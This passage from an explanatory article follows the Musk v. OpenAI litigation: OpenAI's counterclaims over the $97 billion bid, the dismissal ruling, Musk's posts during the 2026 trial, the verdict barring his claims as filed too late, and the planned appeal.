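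But a higher valuation could have given the nonprofit, one of the three companies suing Musk, a larger stake, so he could present part of the alleged harm as a benefit to the charity. OpenAI would answer that a made-up price helps nobody if it drives away the investors needed to fund the mission. OpenAI's strongest evidence is of smaller losses, namely the legal and financial analyses the board commissioned and the time senior employees spent briefing it.

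### The motion to dismiss and the ruling

Musk moved to dismiss the counterclaims in May 2025. According to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), his lawyers argued that his "communications with government officials and opposing counsel" were lawful and protected by California's litigation privilege and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. The privilege shields statements connected with a court case from most civil claims. The doctrine, a federal rule, protects petitions to courts and government unless the petition is a sham.

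These defences fit some of Musk's conduct better than the conduct at the centre of the counterclaims. He had written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, urging them to act against OpenAI and, by OpenAI's account, to force the nonprofit to auction its assets. Those letters were ordinary petitions to government. The letter of intent at least came from his litigation counsel and went to the opposing side. But OpenAI was also complaining about the publicity, which was directed at newspapers rather than a court or regulator.

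On 12 August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers issued an order that "denies plaintiffs' motion to dismiss the counterclaims", as quoted by The American Bazaar. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. She wrote that for an unfair or fraudulent business practice, it was enough for OpenAI "to allege that the bid was a sham and designed to mislead", as quoted in *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* (Belanger, 2025). OpenAI had also alleged that the bid harmed its business.

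She ruled that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's publicity for the bid, because talking to the press was too far removed from arguing a case in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). His Noerr-Pennington argument did not defeat the counterclaims either, since she denied the whole motion. Her view of the privilege would probably leave Musk's posts about the lawsuits unprotected too, because they also addressed the public. But OpenAI had not based a claim on those posts, so she did not need to decide that question.

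Much of the news coverage gave the posts a bigger role. *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) reported that Musk must face claims of trying to harm OpenAI through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and his bid for OpenAI. *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) described the case similarly. Both accounts closely follow the list of grievances in OpenAI's introduction. *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) described narrower counterclaims about publicly sharing the letter of intent, which is closer to the two claims OpenAI made. The posts remained in the case as alleged background, but the judge did not hold that any of them was false, unlawful or part of a coordinated campaign.

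The judge criticized OpenAI as well as Musk, writing that the "gamesmanship of both sides" was "obvious, as each flip flops". In the same ruling she dismissed two of Musk's claims. She found that he still had not given enough detail to show that OpenAI was a racketeering enterprise, according to MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025). The other claim, for breach of an implied covenant, duplicated his contract claim.

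The ruling came during that week's quarrel on X over Apple's app rankings, in which Altman challenged Musk to sign an affidavit denying that he had manipulated X against competitors. OpenAI had not alleged this in its counterclaims. Belanger suggested that the approaching court order caused the quarrel more than the rankings did. That is speculation, and none of the posts she quotes mentions the order.

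### What became of the counterclaims

Musk did win a delay of the counterclaims until after the first phase of the trial, which would deal with his own claims. The judge postponed them because the conduct OpenAI complained about had happened after the breaches Musk alleged. As a result, the jury that heard Musk's claims in spring 2026 was not asked to decide whether he had harassed OpenAI or made a sham bid.

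OpenAI kept accusing Musk of harassment in public, and it now applied the word to the federal suit itself. In January 2026, after the judge found enough evidence to send the case to trial, OpenAI called the suit "baseless and a part of his ongoing pattern of harassment" in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Government. The judge's decision made "baseless" harder to defend, but it did not disprove the harassment accusation, because a plaintiff can have a case worth trying and still want to hurt a competitor.

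The bid also came up before the trial of Musk's own claims, when he asked the judge to exclude evidence about it, xAI's business and the company's chatbot, Grok. In her order of 25 March 2026, she agreed to prevent a "mini-trial" about xAI, but she found his involvement in the company "highly relevant" to his credibility and possible financial motives. She refused to exclude the testimony and exhibits he had attached to the request, and did not discuss the bid separately. She also allowed questions about any attempts by Musk to use political power to harm competitors, and mentioned Stargate as an example.

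On 30 April, while OpenAI's side was cross-examining Musk, his lawyers failed to object to a document. This accidentally opened the way for wide-ranging and potentially damaging evidence about the bid, Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*. The judge paused the trial to question them. The subject was awkward for his legal team because his litigation counsel had sent the letter of intent and, according to OpenAI, given it to the press. In this trial, however, the bid could only affect how the jury judged Musk and his motives. It could not lead to a verdict on the counterclaims.

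The counterclaims were still pending on the day of the verdict in May 2026. The jury's finding that Musk had sued too late did not resolve them, since they concern a bid he made in 2025. No later dismissal, settlement or trial date is known.

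## What part did the posts play at the trial, and what followed?

Musk's posts mattered at the trial even though the counterclaims were not part of it. The judge warned him about posts he wrote on the day of jury selection, and Microsoft's lawyers used a 2020 tweet to argue that he had sued too late. The jury agreed that he had sued too late but gave no reasons, so the tweet's effect on the verdict is unknown.

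### The day of jury selection

Musk spent much of Monday 27 April 2026 posting about the case while the court in Oakland chose jurors. He attacked OpenAI in more than two dozen posts, according to Shopifreaks' *Elon Musk posted more than two dozen times on X attacking OpenAI* (2026). In one post he wrote that he "could have started OpenAI as a for-profit corporation" but had built it for the public good, and that "they stole the charity". In another he blamed "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman", a pun on Brockman's shares. He wrote that Brockman "got tens of billions of stock for himself", while Altman got "dozens of OpenAI side deals". The Washington Examiner's *Judge excoriates Musk for posting about OpenAI case and threatens gag order* (2026) quotes these posts.

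Musk was right about the size of Brockman's stake. Brockman revealed during the trial that it was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit was about whether Brockman got it at the charity's expense, which he and Altman deny. Musk's line about starting a for-profit also has more truth to it than he may have intended, since in 2015 he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

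That day X also carried a post promoting a weeks-old New Yorker investigation of Altman, with a label showing that Musk's account had "boosted" it. Boosting a post means paying X to show it to more people, much like buying an advertisement. Any fee went to a company Musk controls. He could already reach his own followers for free, and Shopifreaks put their number at 240 million, so the boost makes most sense as a way to reach people who don't follow him.

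OpenAI's lawyers complained about the posts on Tuesday morning, before the jurors took their seats. Gonzalez Rogers called Musk to the bench and asked how the court could get anything done "without you making things worse outside the courtroom". Musk replied that OpenAI had started it and that he had answered "only after they posted very publicly about this case", as quoted in Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*.

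His answer has some merit, because OpenAI had been arguing its own case in public, for instance in *The truth Elon left out* earlier that year. But promoting an old magazine article was not a reply to anything OpenAI had posted about the lawsuit, and Musk had been calling Altman a scammer since at least February 2025.

The judge raised the possibility of a gag order, which would have barred the parties from discussing the case in public. American courts rarely use such orders because they restrict speech in advance. The Washington Examiner described her remark as a threat, but BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s social media use questioned as he, Sam Altman arrive* (2026), a Reuters report, said she was "loath" to issue one. She urged Musk to try to control his "propensity to use social media" and added, "Perhaps you've never done that before." According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman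 on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026), she made the same request of his counterparts at OpenAI. Musk, Altman and Brockman agreed to keep their posts about the trial to a minimum.

It is unclear how well they kept to this, because "a minimum" set no specific limit and no count of Musk's posts during the following three weeks is known. No gag order is known to have followed. The agreement did little to reduce Musk's publicity that week, because he was the first witness and the courtroom was full of reporters. On Tuesday he told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity," repeating Monday's post in slightly different words.

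OpenAI's lawyers challenged the slogan. Savitt asked Musk a series of questions about the nonprofit's charitable work, which Musk knew little about, to suggest that he was in no position to say anyone had stolen the nonprofit. Savitt also asked why, if nonprofit ownership mattered so much, Musk had never set up a nonprofit to build artificial general intelligence. Musk answered, "I did. I created OpenAI," and asked why he would create another. Piedmont Exedra called this his best moment under cross-examination.

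Altman also told the jury about Musk's public attacks, saying near the end of his testimony that it had been "extremely painful" to see someone he had respected so much "continue to publicly attack us". This was a personal grievance that the jury did not have to rule on.

### The text to Brockman

On the weekend before jury selection, Musk texted Brockman to find out whether he was interested in settling. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", and added, "If you insist, so it will be." This account comes from a court filing OpenAI made on 3 May, as reported in *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (Rooprai and Seetharaman, 2026). Neither Musk nor his lawyer immediately answered the reporters' request for comment.

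OpenAI wanted the jury to see the exchange. It argued that the message proved that Musk's "motivation in pursuing this lawsuit is to attack a competitor and its ...", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wants Musk text to OpenAI's Brockman about settlement submitted as evidence* (2026). The judge had already found Musk's role at xAI relevant because his motive affected how far jurors should believe him.

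Musk told Brockman in the text that the public would soon hate him, and within two days he posted more than two dozen attacks. If OpenAI quoted the text accurately, it is the closest thing to a statement of intent behind any of Musk's posts. But he may have been predicting what the trial would do to Brockman's and Altman's reputations. His lawyers were about to question witnesses about Brockman's private journal and Altman's honesty, and much of that would have reached the public even if Musk had posted nothing. His refusal of Brockman's proposal doesn't prove bad faith either, because the proposal would have ended the suit without giving the nonprofit any of the money Musk was seeking for it.

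Gonzalez Rogers excluded the text message as a settlement communication. Federal evidence rules generally stop either side from using statements made in settlement talks to prove or disprove a disputed claim, because people would otherwise be afraid to negotiate. A judge may admit such statements for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased, and OpenAI's argument about motive was close to that exception. Newspapers reported the message, but it was not part of the evidence before the jury.

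### "Captured by Microsoft"

The Musk post that most helped the defence was more than five years old. Its age mattered because there was a deadline for suing. The judge told jurors to count back a set period from the day Musk sued each defendant. If he knew, or should have known, before the resulting cutoff date that he had a claim, he had sued too late and the claim failed, however strong it was otherwise. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* gives the periods from her instructions, and Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists who faced each claim.

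| Claim | Defendants | Date Musk sued | Time allowed | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's nonprofit | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit business | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

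The verdict form put Microsoft's cutoff in November 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The November 2022 date that has also appeared in print is a mistake.

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, to Microsoft. A Twitter user called @WholeMarsCatalog tagged Musk and wrote that he had thought OpenAI was supposed to "democratize this tech". Another user suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI", a joke Musk used against OpenAI in March 2024. On 24 September Musk wrote, "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

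Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead lawyer, confronted Musk with the thread on 30 April. He first got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", which made it hard for Musk to dismiss the tweet as a joke or an exaggeration. Cohen then pressed him to agree that he had fully understood in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. After Musk confirmed that he had made the statement, Cohen asked no more questions.

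The tweet predates every cutoff in the table. If Musk could have sued on the day he posted it, his three years for the trust claim ended on 24 September 2023. He missed that deadline by more than ten months when he sued OpenAI and by almost fourteen months when he sued Microsoft. His February 2024 state suit would not have made the claim timely either, because by this reckoning it was already five months late.

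Musk told Cohen that he had meant what he wrote, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and was free to release its technology to the public. In effect, he was saying that in 2020 he had suspected but not known. His lawyers argued that the decisive change came in 2023, with a new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which Molo called a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument. Musk testified that he had not objected to Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 because OpenAI had capped the returns. He said capped investments in a charity's subsidiary were acceptable unless the cap was so high that it hardly limited profits. By his account, the 2023 deal gave Microsoft valuable rights to the technology and a larger share of the profits.

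This is a reasonable answer on the investments. It would be harsh to make donors sue at the first sign of trouble. The tweet also contains nothing about donations or anyone getting rich, so it is weaker evidence on unjust enrichment than on openness.

But the judge's instructions covered what Musk should have known as well as what he knew, so a suspicion could still count against him if it should have led him to the facts. He had also used almost the same words before and after the supposed change. In 2020 he tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and in February 2023 that it was "effectively controlled by Microsoft". The 2023 tweet fell well within the time limit, but the 2020 tweet made it difficult for him to present Microsoft's control as a recent discovery.

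The defendants' argument was awkward too, because they needed jurors to believe that Musk had known about the alleged wrong for years while denying that there had been any wrong. This was less of a problem for Microsoft. To win against it, Musk had to show that it actually knew of a breach, and it would not have learned about conditions on his gifts from a tweet about "capture." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never called him to object at any of three milestones in the partnership, although Musk had his personal number. Microsoft could therefore argue both that Musk had known enough to complain in public and that he had never told the company about the conditions he now claimed.

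Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, said after the trial that its case on timing had relied mainly on what Musk knew in the early years. He knew that the mission would need billions of dollars, and he had pushed for a for-profit company under his own control. The case did not depend on the tweet. Musk also testified that he had read only the headline of a term sheet about the new structure, which Reuters dates to 2017 and Piedmont Exedra to 2018, both well before the cutoff. That testimony helped him deny that he knew the details, but it also raised the question of why he had not read them.

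Microsoft gave the tweet far more prominence. Cohen returned to it throughout the trial and ended his closing argument with "Just remember the tweet." His colleague Jay Jurata later called this "your whole statute-of-limitations case in four words", in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Lawyers who have just won tend to overrate their own tactics, and his remark isn't evidence of what persuaded the jury.

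### The verdict

After eleven days of testimony, the nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict on 18 May 2026 in about two hours. They answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, finding that the statute of limitations barred the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. Chakraborty reports that, under the form's instructions, they then had to skip the other questions, including whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

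The jurors therefore never considered the claim against Microsoft, for which Cohen had introduced the tweet. They could still have held the tweet against Musk in deciding the claims against OpenAI, but they could also have relied on the 2017 negotiations, the term sheet, the creation of the capped-profit company in 2019 or any combination of these. They also skipped OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the argument that Musk's own misconduct should prevent him from winning. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that defence concerned his efforts to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival business.

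The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to disagree. She accepted its finding immediately and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying that "there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Within hours, Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said no one who had followed the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and added, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He promised to appeal, warning of "a precedent to loot charities".

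Musk was right that the merits remain undecided, but that also leaves him with no finding of theft to cite. The word "technicality" is misleading too, because the jury had to judge his own conduct by deciding what he knew, or should have known, and when. Because the finding concerns what one donor knew, it sets no precedent that allows people to loot charities.

Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, overstated the jury's finding. He told reporters that it confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to the Free Press Journal, but the jurors did not answer any question about Musk's motives or hypocrisy.

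### The appeal and the July exchange

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Some headlines reported this as if he had already appealed, but a party can normally appeal only when the trial court has finished with the whole case. Musk and xAI's antitrust claims against OpenAI are still pending, as are OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk therefore asked the court for permission to file an interlocutory appeal, meaning one made before the case ends. OpenAI opposed the request, Savitt told The American Lawyer in May.

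If the appeal goes ahead, it looks unlikely to succeed. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the timing of Musk's claims was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The "WHEN" in Musk's post is also a factual question. The use of an advisory jury adds some uncertainty. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would then have to look to Gonzalez Rogers's own reasons for dismissing the claims.

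Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that in July she issued an order that could lead to the court considering the antitrust claims, although she had been sceptical of them. The order was good news for Musk on those claims, but it could also delay the end of the case and therefore his ordinary right to appeal. As of early December 2026, no decision on his request and no Ninth Circuit ruling is known.

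Musk wrote about Altman the same way after losing. Apple sued OpenAI in the same week of July, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. Musk, who was suing Apple in Texas, took its side and wrote, "Scam Altman strikes again." He followed this with "He takes scamming to a whole new level" and a picture of Altman captioned "I'm doing this because I love it," explaining that "this" meant scamming.

Altman answered in kind this time, addressing Musk as "Homeboy" and writing that Musk was the one "selling public market investors on short-term space datacenters", a reference to SpaceX's plan to put computing hardware in orbit. Musk replied that SpaceX would start flying them the following year and that Altman could perhaps come to see them "if your parole officer approves". PYMNTS's *Musk and Altman Sling Scam Accusations Following Apple Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the exchange, the latest one found between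 the two men. The parole joke implies that Altman has a criminal conviction, but Musk's case against him was civil, and Musk had dropped its fraud claims before the trial began.
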